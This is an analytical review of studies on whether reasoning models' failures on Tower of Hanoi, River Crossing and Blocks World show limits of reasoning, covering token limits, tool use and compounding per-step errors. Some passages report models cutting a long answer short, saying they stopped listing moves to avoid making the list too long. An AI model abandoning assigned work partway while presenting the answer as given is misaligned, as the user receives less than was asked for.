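At eight disks, the list of moves takes up only 4% of the token allowance. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) assume eight tokens per move and also put the limit at about 13 disks. They say this matches the failures Apple reported, but those failures began five or six disks earlier.

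The remaining objection is that models cut long lists short. Lawsen cites a replication posted on Twitter in which a model began the list correctly and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A grader that only checks moves counts this as a failure to solve the puzzle.

Apple's researchers reply that the first error comes early, typically around move 40 of 255 at eight disks (another passage of the paper says 50) and around move 100 of 1,023 at ten disks. They also dropped all results for more than 12 disks, where the token limit does matter. The early errors refute the claim that models ran out of tokens. They are weaker evidence against the claim that models stop voluntarily, because the paper doesn't mention lists that break off partway when it describes its filter or its scoring. Counting how many failed lists contained an illegal move, and how many were correct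 up to the point where they stopped, would settle the question.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves before its first error with ten disks, but sometimes fewer than 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten, so if the model was following that solution, it made mistakes in the larger puzzle on moves it got right in the smaller one. The position of the first error varies a good deal between samples, but the difference is hard to explain by a lack of output space, and it supports Apple's view that the models apply the procedure inconsistently.

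Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure how often models give up because of the answer's length. They gave six models puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and used a language model to flag reasoning that described the full answer as too long or impractical to write. Such remarks appeared in 73% of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those by DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models Apple's study focused on. The share was 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20% for o4-mini, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

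These shares are rough. In a check against three human readers, the automatic method flagged 21% of the replies the readers had cleared and missed 20% of those they had marked. The three lowest shares are no higher than that false-alarm rate. A remark about length also doesn't prove that length caused the failure, since a model may comment on length and then make an ordinary mistake. Still, Lawsen's explanation could account for a good part of what Apple saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, but it fits the other models less well.

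In a more direct test from the same study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such remarks. They trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. At seven disks, the share of replies with remarks about length fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one extra success in 30 attempts. At five disks, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. At least in this model, giving up was not the main reason the boundary was where it was.

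### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also changed the answer format. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens, while the programs took fewer than 5,000. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no exact figures and ran only a few trials.

This result for 15 disks is less impressive than it looks, because a correct recursive program works for any number of disks. A model that can write one for three disks can write one for 15 or 50, so the accuracy curve would be flat and show no boundary. Apple's researchers add that programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data. The test does show that the models can state the full plan, which is what Lawsen needed to counter the suggestion that they had lost track of how to solve the puzzle.

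Apple found that giving models the procedure doesn't help, and Lawsen found that models can supply it themselves. Both results indicate that the models fail at executing the procedure, so the experiments agree on this point more than the papers' titles suggest. The two sides still disagree about whether a system that knows a procedure but cannot carry it out for 255 steps has failed to reason.

Shojaee and colleagues say that the models did stop reasoning, because their definition of reasoning includes following logical steps reliably. The usual test for such a definition is whether it would also apply to people, but Apple's study had no human comparison. Even Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which takes the study as strong evidence against current AI, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. If a person explained the recursive rule correctly and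 then slipped at move 40, we would more naturally call them careless than unable to reason.

### Sampling and the meaning of zero

Another objection is that random sampling caused the collapse. At temperature 1, a long list of moves gives many chances for one unlucky token to spoil an otherwise sound answer. Apple tested this by rerunning DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. The model then solved nothing at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had scored 18.2% there and dropped to zero only at nine. The researchers conclude that sampling did not cause the collapse and even delayed it slightly.

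That conclusion is reasonable but limited. At temperature zero, repeated attempts at the same puzzle are nearly identical, so a score of zero may reflect little more than one wrong answer repeated many times. That score cannot be compared directly with a success rate over varied samples. Temperature zero also does not prevent errors that occur when the model assigns the highest probability to the wrong next token.

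The 18.2% is more informative because it shows that R1 could sometimes solve eight disks, writing out at least 255 moves without a mistake. Its boundary at this setting is at least eight disks with a 10% threshold and below eight with a 50% threshold. The figure is also imprecise. No whole number of successes out of 25 gives 18.2%, and the paper states no other total. Four successes out of 22 would fit if the filter had removed three replies, and the true rate could then be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

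*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the number of moves from the number of disks. It keeps the puzzle at ten disks, labels them in random order so that a memorised solution doesn't help, and varies how many of the opening moves the model must give. Accuracy collapses as this number grows, in a way that fits a build-up of small random errors.

### A few moves at a time

If models fail because the full answer is too long, they should do better when asked for a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a fixed number of moves, started the next request from the resulting position, and continued until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten.

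The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Because no single reply was long, this is probably the best evidence that reply length alone does not explain the collapse. Small, occasional errors could still explain it, since a trial at eight disks needs at least 255 correct moves. With ten trials per level, zero successes at a level is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

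The researchers then let two copies of the model take turns, each continuing from the other's moves. This did worse, and the copies began to struggle at four disks, which takes only 15 moves. They seldom broke the rules, but in most trials they moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal. They also kept using many tokens, while the single model used fewer tokens per request on the hardest puzzles.

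The paper interprets the looping as an inability to carry out long strategies. But other models solve four disks almost every time in a single reply, so the poor result seems to come from having two copies of the model alternate. It would therefore be wrong to read a boundary of about four disks as a limit of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### With and without tools

Khan and colleagues object to the ban on tools. They think the models were failing at execution inside a very restrictive interface. They call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools an "agentic gap", and recommend testing every model in both conditions.

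Their own demonstration used River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved an instance with 20 pairs of travellers by testing its first plan, finding that the plan failed, and replacing it with one that worked. GPT-4o had the same interpreter but ran a flawed plan without noticing the flaw, so a tool helps only a model that uses it well. They report no experiment on Tower of Hanoi, but a model with an interpreter would almost certainly succeed there, since the interpreter would only have to run Lawsen's programs.

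Apple's reply compares using tools to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a fair defence of the test as a measure of unaided execution. The researchers also ask how a model that cannot reliably perform sequential steps could be trusted to write complex code. For this puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct program in Lawsen's test but failed to write out the list of moves in Apple's. A model can therefore write a procedure as code even when it fails to execute that procedure token by token.

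Apple's figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to let a model handle a long sequence of actions without a code interpreter. The figure with tools is more useful for judging what a deployed AI agent could accomplish, because agents can usually run code.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues gave models a different kind of tool, which moved one disk per call. The environment blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, so the model no longer had to keep track of the disks. The model also saw its full history of moves at every step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 attempted puzzles of up to eight disks with this tool.

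When the models acted move by move, their success rates collapsed earlier than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Like the two copies of Gemini, they fell into loops. At eight disks, about 40% of the time that a model returned to an earlier position, it repeated a sequence of moves it had already made from there. The authors suggest that a model can reproduce a sequence memorised in training when it writes the solution in one pass, but loses this help when it acts move by move.

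The experiment is evidence that keeping track of the disks is not the only difficulty. It is weak evidence about reasoning models, because only the non-reasoning versions used the environment and each result comes from a single run. It also does not test the main claim of the "agentic gap" comment, because the tool could move a disk but not run a program.

### Where later models fail

Igbinedion and colleagues published accuracy for each number of disks, for six models released in 2025. They did not test nine or eleven disks.

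| Model | 6 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95% | 83% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 82% | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 74% | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 88% | 66% | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 60% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 52% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

Nothing special happens at eight disks in these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy falls from 92% to 8% between six and ten disks, a fairly gradual decline when measured in disks, although the number of moves grows sixteenfold. For o4-mini, the boundary is 6 disks at a 90% accuracy threshold, 8 at 50% and 10 at 10%. More moves mean more chances of error, but this explains only part of the decline. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made errors at the same rate per move as with six disks, it would have solved about 71% of the eight-disk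 puzzles instead of 41%.

The figures should be read with caution. The study describes 30 problems per level, but 55% and several other entries don't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 30. The Claude models' results at 12 disks are especially doubtful. This prompt asked for each move as a sentence, which takes about 25 tokens in Claude's encoding, so a full solution needs about 102,000 tokens, but the models' limit was 64,000. The paper says that every puzzle fitted within the limits and reports a few successes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 12 disks, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. For most of the other models, the solution takes about 53,000 of roughly 60,000 available tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

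Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, including two stronger ones, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report results by difficulty level instead of by number of disks. All six models solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but at the fourth only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse. The other four collapsed, including GPT-5 Pro, even though it was the best model across the study's nine puzzles.

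Their scoring counts a complete solution that breaks a rule as a "fail", and a reply with no complete, readable solution within the token budget as a "collapse". GPT-5 Pro's collapse at the fourth level therefore means that its answer was missing, unreadable or unfinished. Lawsen said graders mistake this kind of failure for an inability to reason. The researchers did not raise the token budget for harder levels.

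They also define a collapse threshold as the difficulty at which accuracy falls most steeply. Every falling curve has such a point, even if it falls gently, so finding one is not evidence of a collapse. They hypothesize that real reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt decline suggests pattern matching. But they also note that small errors at each step are enough to make accuracy fall sharply in this puzzle.

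Results on a wider range of tasks suggest that language models have become better at planning since Apple's tests. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave recent models 360 new tasks based on the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner, and GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners. The tasks did not include Tower of Hanoi, so the results do not show how many disks current models can handle. But they are evidence against treating the failures of early 2025 as a general limit on planning, and the boundaries in the table above are probably too low for current models.

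### How far the evidence reaches

The narrowest of the three claims that a failure might support is well established. Reasoning models from early 2025 became unreliable at around eight disks, and almost always failed by ten or twelve, when they had to write out every move in one reply without tools. Different research groups found this with different prompts.

Nobody in this debate found a way to make these models reliably write out several hundred moves. Supplying the procedure, setting the temperature to zero and asking for a few moves at a time all failed to do so. This does not show that the models would fail under any reasonable conditions. R1 solved some eight-disk puzzles under Apple's own conditions, and writing a program avoids the difficulty altogether. None of these studies fine-tuned the main models Apple tested, and an argument that the models are unable to do this would have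 to cover fine-tuning too.

The studies provide almost no evidence of a limit on language models in general. Establishing one would require a reason why later models must fail at the same point, and the studies give none. Even among models released in a single year, accuracy at eight disks ranged from 22% to 61%.

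## River Crossing and Blocks World: when puzzle size does not measure difficulty

In Tower of Hanoi, every extra disk lengthens the solution and leaves the method unchanged, so the number of disks is a reasonable difficulty parameter. Size measures difficulty much less well in two other puzzles from the Apple study. In River Crossing, a hundred pairs of people can be easier to move than five, and some of the puzzles in the first version of the study had no solution. In Blocks World, one model's accuracy reached zero at 4 blocks or at 30, depending on the sampling temperature.

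### Which crossings are possible

In River Crossing, a group of actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. Each actor has their own agent, and no actor can be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The boat cannot travel empty, so somebody has to bring it back after each trip. A solution lists the passengers on every crossing.

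Whether a River Crossing puzzle has a solution depends on the number of pairs and the size of the boat. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, a boat for two people can take at most three pairs across, a boat for three can take at most five, and a boat for four or more can take any number.

The agents limit how many pairs can cross. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. Suppose the boat holds three people. The first agents to land on the far bank must form complete pairs there, and since at most three agents fit in the boat, there are at most three such pairs. Someone then has to row back. If all three agents return, they have made no progress. The only other safe choice is for one complete pair to return, which leaves two pairs on the far bank. Sending a single pair over again would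 undo that trip, so all the remaining agents must cross at once. The boat holds only three of them, so at most five pairs can cross in total.

A boat that holds four people removes this bottleneck. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the group repeats this until everyone has crossed. Every actor stays with their agent throughout, and 100 pairs need at most 197 crossings.

### The impossible puzzles

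The first version of the Apple study used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for all larger ones. Puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with a three-person boat, and the grader counted every attempt at them as a failure. Lawsen pointed this out in his comment and added that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he shows no reply in which a model did so. Such a reply would be hard to interpret, because o4-mini sometimes declared solvable versions of this puzzle impossible.

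In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the cases with six or more pairs. They maintain that their finding of a collapse still holds, because the collapse already occurs at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that puzzle, making its first mistake as early as the fourth crossing.

The correction leaves the reported boundary in place but removes most of the evidence about what lies beyond it. A perfect solver would also have scored zero from six pairs upward, so those zeros are not evidence of a collapse. The remaining curve covers only two to five pairs, and the boat's capacity increases from two to three at four pairs. As a result, four pairs need nine crossings while three pairs need eleven, so the larger puzzle has the shorter solution.

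The study also includes part of Claude's reasoning about the smallest case, with two pairs. Claude rejected legal moves three times because it wrongly thought an actor would be on a different bank from their agent. It then missed a real violation in its final answer, where the third crossing left the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was across the river. This is only one example, but Claude's difficulty here was applying the rule, since two pairs require very little search.

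### Five pairs are harder than a hundred

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. They ran ten trials for each combination of group size and boat capacity.

| Pairs | Boat holds | Crossings needed | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 2 | 5 or 11 | Little difficulty |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | Hard |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | Hardest |
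| 6 or more | 3 | No solution | Not tested |
| 100 | 4 | At most 197 | Solved reliably |

The model also used the most tokens on four and five pairs. In Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, it used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it could not solve.

The bottleneck explains much of this pattern. With five pairs and a boat for three, every solution must include the same sequence: three agents join their actors, one pair returns, and the last three agents cross together. Any other choice at those points breaks the rule or returns to an earlier position. With a boat for four, the pairs can go in any order, and the model only has to repeat one routine. In these trials, difficulty rose with the scarcity of valid solutions, not with the number of people.

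A boundary stated in pairs therefore has no fixed meaning. Ten pairs are easy to move with a boat that holds four but impossible with one that holds three. If we ordered Gemini's results by number of pairs, the rule "last level that passes" would put its boundary at 100 pairs or more, while "last level before the first failure" could put it at three.

Scarcity of solutions may not fully explain the difficulty, however. The puzzles with a boat for four have many solutions, but they also have a method that fits in one sentence, and either could have made them easy. Three pairs with a boat for two and five pairs with a boat for three are both exactly at the limit of 2*k* − 1, and both take 11 crossings. Yet the replication reports that the cases with a boat for two posed little challenge. If those cases included three pairs, something besides scarcity must have made the five-pair puzzle harder,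 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with the puzzle that Apple's claim of a collapse now depends on.

One possible explanation is memorization. The classic form of this puzzle has three couples and a boat for two, and it appears in a Latin collection preserved in a ninth-century manuscript. The version with five pairs and a boat for three is much less common.

The paper is wrong to say that groups of more than five pairs with a boat for three have a "broader solution space", because by its own rule those puzzles have no solutions. Gemini moved groups that large across the river only when the boat held more than three.

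Some more recent models have also done well on River Crossing. Of the six that Utsho and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview stayed stable, while the other four often collapsed between the second and sixth difficulty levels. The study sensibly treats the number of pairs and the size of the boat together as the difficulty parameter. But it does not list the values used at each level, so readers cannot tell which puzzle a model faced when it collapsed at level 4.

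### Blocks World: the shortest solution or any solution

In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target arrangement, moving only the top block of a stack each time. Apple's puzzles start with the blocks divided alphabetically between two stacks, with a third space free, and end with all of them interleaved in one stack. With four blocks, A starts under B and C starts under D, and it takes seven moves to reach the final stack, which is D, B, C, A from the bottom up.

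The original prompt was to find the shortest sequence of moves, but the checker accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. Lawsen points out that finding the shortest sequence is much harder. A good algorithm can find a nearly shortest solution in time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every arrangement. A model that followed the instruction might therefore waste effort trying to shorten a solution that would already have passed.

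Nobody has measured how much this mattered. NP-hardness concerns the hardest arrangements, and Apple's all follow one regular pattern, which may be much easier. Still, the mismatch makes the accuracy curve hard to interpret. The models' accuracy at finding shortest solutions can't have been higher than the reported figures, since the checker also accepted longer ones. Their accuracy at finding any solution might have been higher if the prompt had asked for any solution. The revised prompt no longer contains the word "minimum".

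The original prompt for Checker Jumping also asked for the minimum number of moves, but this did no harm. Checkers cannot move backwards, so every solution has the same length.

### Four blocks or thirty

When Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 on Blocks World at temperature zero, its accuracy collapsed at 4 blocks. With sampling, it solved 44.1% of attempts at 4 blocks and did not collapse until 30. The paper concludes that failure occurs at "roughly the same points" with or without sampling, and that sampling delays it slightly. This fits Tower of Hanoi, where the collapse points were eight and nine disks, but not Blocks World.

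Most of this gap comes from defining collapse as a score of zero. R1 scores 44.1% at 4 blocks, so with a 50% threshold its boundary is below 4 blocks in both conditions, unless its accuracy recovers on larger puzzles. The two conditions differ because R1 occasionally solves puzzles of more than 4 blocks, but only with sampling.

As in Tower of Hanoi, a score at temperature zero reflects little more than a single attempt, because Apple's regular pattern gives just one puzzle for each number of blocks.

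Like the 18.2% for eight disks, the 44.1% cannot come from 25 attempts. Discarded replies cannot explain this mismatch, because a rate of 44.1% requires at least 34 attempts.

### Counting moves instead

Pairs, blocks and disks are not comparable, and the number of moves in the shortest solution does not provide a common scale of difficulty either. Apple's researchers, who call this number compositional depth, found that accuracy fell as it rose within each type of puzzle, but that the relationship did not hold across types. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but consistently failed River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take about 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11.

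Lawsen attributes this to the branching factor, which is the number of options at each step. He argues that solution length measures only how much a solver has to write, without counting how much it has to decide. He gives Tower of Hanoi a branching factor of 1 because a simple rule determines each move. In Blocks World, the number of options grows with the square of the number of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such comparisons apply as puzzles become very large, whereas the models failed on small ones. At those sizes, they say, River Crossing has by far the smaller search space. Formulas from Utsho and colleagues support this claim. River Crossing with three pairs has 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements of people and boat, while Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 3⁸ = 6,561. The safety rule excludes 84 of the 128, leaving 44.

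Most positions in Tower of Hanoi allow three legal moves, so Lawsen's branching factor of 1 applies only to a solver that already knows the method. Apple's count describes a solver that has no method and must search. Lawsen's test showed that models can write a program for Tower of Hanoi, so they know the method. His explanation therefore works best if models have learned a method for Tower of Hanoi but not for River Crossing, which makes it similar to the explanation Apple prefers.

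The study suggests that familiarity explains the difference, because examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in training data. This is doubtful as stated, because the classic puzzle has three pairs. It is more plausible that written-out solutions are rare for River Crossing and common for Tower of Hanoi, where a short program can generate them for any number of disks. But the study did not examine any training data or test whether training on River Crossing would remove the difference.

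Checking a move also takes more work in River Crossing than in Tower of Hanoi. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver compares the top disks of two pegs, while in River Crossing it has to consider everyone in the boat and on both banks. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, 175 groups of passengers could make the first crossing, but only 30 are safe. If models often misapply the safety rule, as Claude did with two pairs, they could fail within a few crossings even though the search space is tiny.

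Which puzzle is harder depends on the model, so no fixed rate for converting crossings into disk moves would fit every model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made many more correct moves in Tower of Hanoi than in River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro could list the crossings for 100 pairs in River Crossing but failed at eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. GPT-5 Pro was stable on River Crossing but collapsed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi.

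Utsho and colleagues nevertheless number the levels of their nine puzzles so that each level should add a comparable amount of difficulty in every puzzle. Their results contradict this, since all six models solved the third level of Rubik's Cube but only two solved the first level of Sudoku. The study's overall accuracy curve, which falls most steeply between the third and fourth levels, therefore depends on which puzzles it includes.

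In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues say that they use complexity mostly to track a model's behaviour within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles. This restriction is right, but the study breaks it when comparing reasoning models with standard ones at equal numbers of tokens. There it averages the results over all four puzzles, which assumes that "medium complexity" means much the same in each. For River Crossing, the restriction is too loose. The boat changes after three pairs, so only two comparisons between neighbouring sizes vary the number of pairs alone: two pairs with three, and four with five.

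## Running sums: how small errors at each step produce a sharp fall in accuracy

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will still fail most tasks that need 70 or more correct steps in a row. Such small errors can make accuracy fall steeply without any sudden loss of ability. In Tower of Hanoi, they explain much of the collapse at around eight disks.

### From one step to many

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, its step accuracy. Suppose also that *p* is the same at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The probability of getting *t* steps right is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or $p^t$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to that rate:

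$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and then tests its assumptions. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives a length of 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so an improvement from 99% to 99.5% would extend it from 69 steps to 138, though the improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps. The paper's title refers to how progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

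Applied to Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these success rates:

| Disks | Moves | 99% step accuracy | 99.9% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The 99% curve declines smoothly when plotted against the number of moves, and is steepest at the start. It looks like a collapse when the horizontal axis is the number of disks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. The disk scale also makes progress look smaller, since cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the reachable number of moves by ten but adds only 3.3 disks.

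Measured scores look much like this. With a constant error rate of 0.25% per move, a model would solve 85% of puzzles with six disks, 73% with seven, 53% with eight and 8% with ten. Igbinedion and colleagues measured 92%, 74%, 41% and 8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With about 30 puzzles per level, chance could account for the differences. Extrapolating from the six-disk score alone gives a much worse match at eight disks, but a score of 92% on 30 puzzles gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

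Lawsen applies the same formula to tokens. An answer of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a ten-disk solution, has less than a 37% chance of being perfect if each token is right with probability 0.9999, and less than 0.005% if the probability is 0.999. He objects to treating this as a fundamental limit of language models, because the formula assumes that models cannot detect their limitations and adapt to them. His evidence is the replies in which a model stopped listing moves because the list was getting too long. Those models adapted, but stopping early guaranteed an incomplete answer. A stronger objection is that a model may detect and correct a wrong move while reasoning, before it answers, which can keep its success rate well above $p^t$.

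### What the first errors show

If step accuracy is constant, the number of disks doesn't affect where the first mistake occurs. This prediction seems to conflict with Shojaee and colleagues' observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten.

Single runs can't show whether the error rate per step is constant, because even at a constant rate the position of the first mistake varies widely. At 99% step accuracy, the first mistake comes within the first 50 moves in about 40% of attempts and after move 100 in 37%, so one early failure with twelve disks and one late failure with ten are unsurprising. Only a difference in the average position of the first mistake that persists over many attempts would contradict the formula. With 25 attempts per level, each average would be uncertain by about a fifth.

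The eight-disk results are harder to explain with a constant error rate. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts. A constant error rate that produced this score would put the typical first mistake in the failed attempts at around move 79, but Apple's researchers report first errors at around move 40 or 50. If those figures apply to R1, its failures came earlier than a constant error rate would predict from its score. One explanation is that some attempts go wrong quickly, while others proceed with hardly any risk of error.

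*A model of errors in transformers* offers a different formula. Its experiments used about 200 samples at each length, on eight tasks including Tower of Hanoi, and independent errors at each step did not fit the results well. The paper proposes that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, that these inaccuracies add up over the text, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. The resulting curve has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is

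$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If this curve and the constant-error curve both pass through 50% at 100 steps, the constant-error curve gives 71% at 50 steps and 25% at 200, while this one gives 94% and 16%. Its flatter top and steeper drop make it look more like a collapse, even when the axis counts steps.

*A model of errors in transformers* reports a good fit in nearly every case. In the Hanoi test, accuracy followed the predicted curve even though the prompt included an algorithm that gives each move directly, which the paper presents as evidence against a failure of reasoning. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt forced the model to use one digit-by-digit method. However, a good fit does not confirm the mechanism, because a version in which the noise accumulates more slowly fits about as well, and the researchers did not measure the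 noise inside the models.

### A task that supplies the plan

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they built a task that requires no planning and no knowledge from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word has the value −64, the right answer is −7.

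The models first did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this, which is too high to fit its near-perfect first turn. The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had added the right amount to its previous total, and found that this accuracy fell as the task went on.

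Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task needs no additional knowledge. When the researchers tested each part of the task separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and adding pairs of them. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, and fell further when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found something similar in the same family of models. Inserting blocks of text during a long task harmed their ability to keep a running count far more than their ability to process individual items.

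### Errors that lead to more errors

As a task goes on, the conversation gets longer and fills up with the model's own mistakes, and either change could lower accuracy. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. This effect was smaller in larger models and nearly vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But the more errors the researchers planted in the history, the worse every model did, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to be followed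 by another mistake.

A model that noticed the false total and replaced it with the true one would be scored as wrong, because its answer would not follow from the previous total. This can't explain much of the effect, since models that answer directly could not add up more than about six words at once, let alone a hundred.

With self-conditioning, errors are not independent, because an early mistake raises the risk of later ones. Long runs therefore fail more often than the first few steps would suggest, and results vary more from run to run. By itself, self-conditioning doesn't change how long a model goes before its first mistake, so it cannot explain an early first error in Tower of Hanoi.

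Several remedies helped only partly. Asking the models to check their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking used up the available context sooner. Removing all but the most recent turns from the conversation worked better, though this is possible only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of AI agents failing at tasks in software environments. They judged that something like it appeared in roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Judging whether an agent repeated an error *because* of an earlier one is quite subjective, so these figures are only suggestive.

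### Reasoning models last longer

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. Or the models may have ignored the planted errors, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary chain of thought did not remove self-conditioning in Gemma 3.

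The researchers then gave models a long list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy were the same at every step, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900. The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from 20 to 50 runs, but the gap between GPT-5 and the others is too large to be due to chance.

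A model that can sum 2,176 words may not be able to list 2,176 moves in Tower of Hanoi. It can add numbers in any order or in groups, but each move depends on the position left by the previous one.

Reasoning also doesn't make step accuracy constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested this more directly than the Hanoi results allow. The task was a chain of calculations in which each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from the longer task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.

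Three further experiments gave the same result on new chains. In one, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The effect was larger in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. When its task grew from 48 steps to 96, its accuracy on the first 48 fell by 31.5 percentage points.

Most of the effect in Qwen3-8B came from the length of the input. The prompt lists the numbers for every step, and a longer list lowered accuracy even when the model had to report only the first 24 results. In gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more steps also lowered accuracy. The Hanoi prompt hardly grows with the number of disks, so of the two, only the effect of asking for more steps could explain earlier errors on larger puzzles.

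Current models still do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate events in a three-dimensional scene. On one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about one-fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. The drop was much smaller when it worked through Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model edit and run code. Each step in this benchmark is a whole stage of a physical process, so 13 steps may take much more work than 13 additions.

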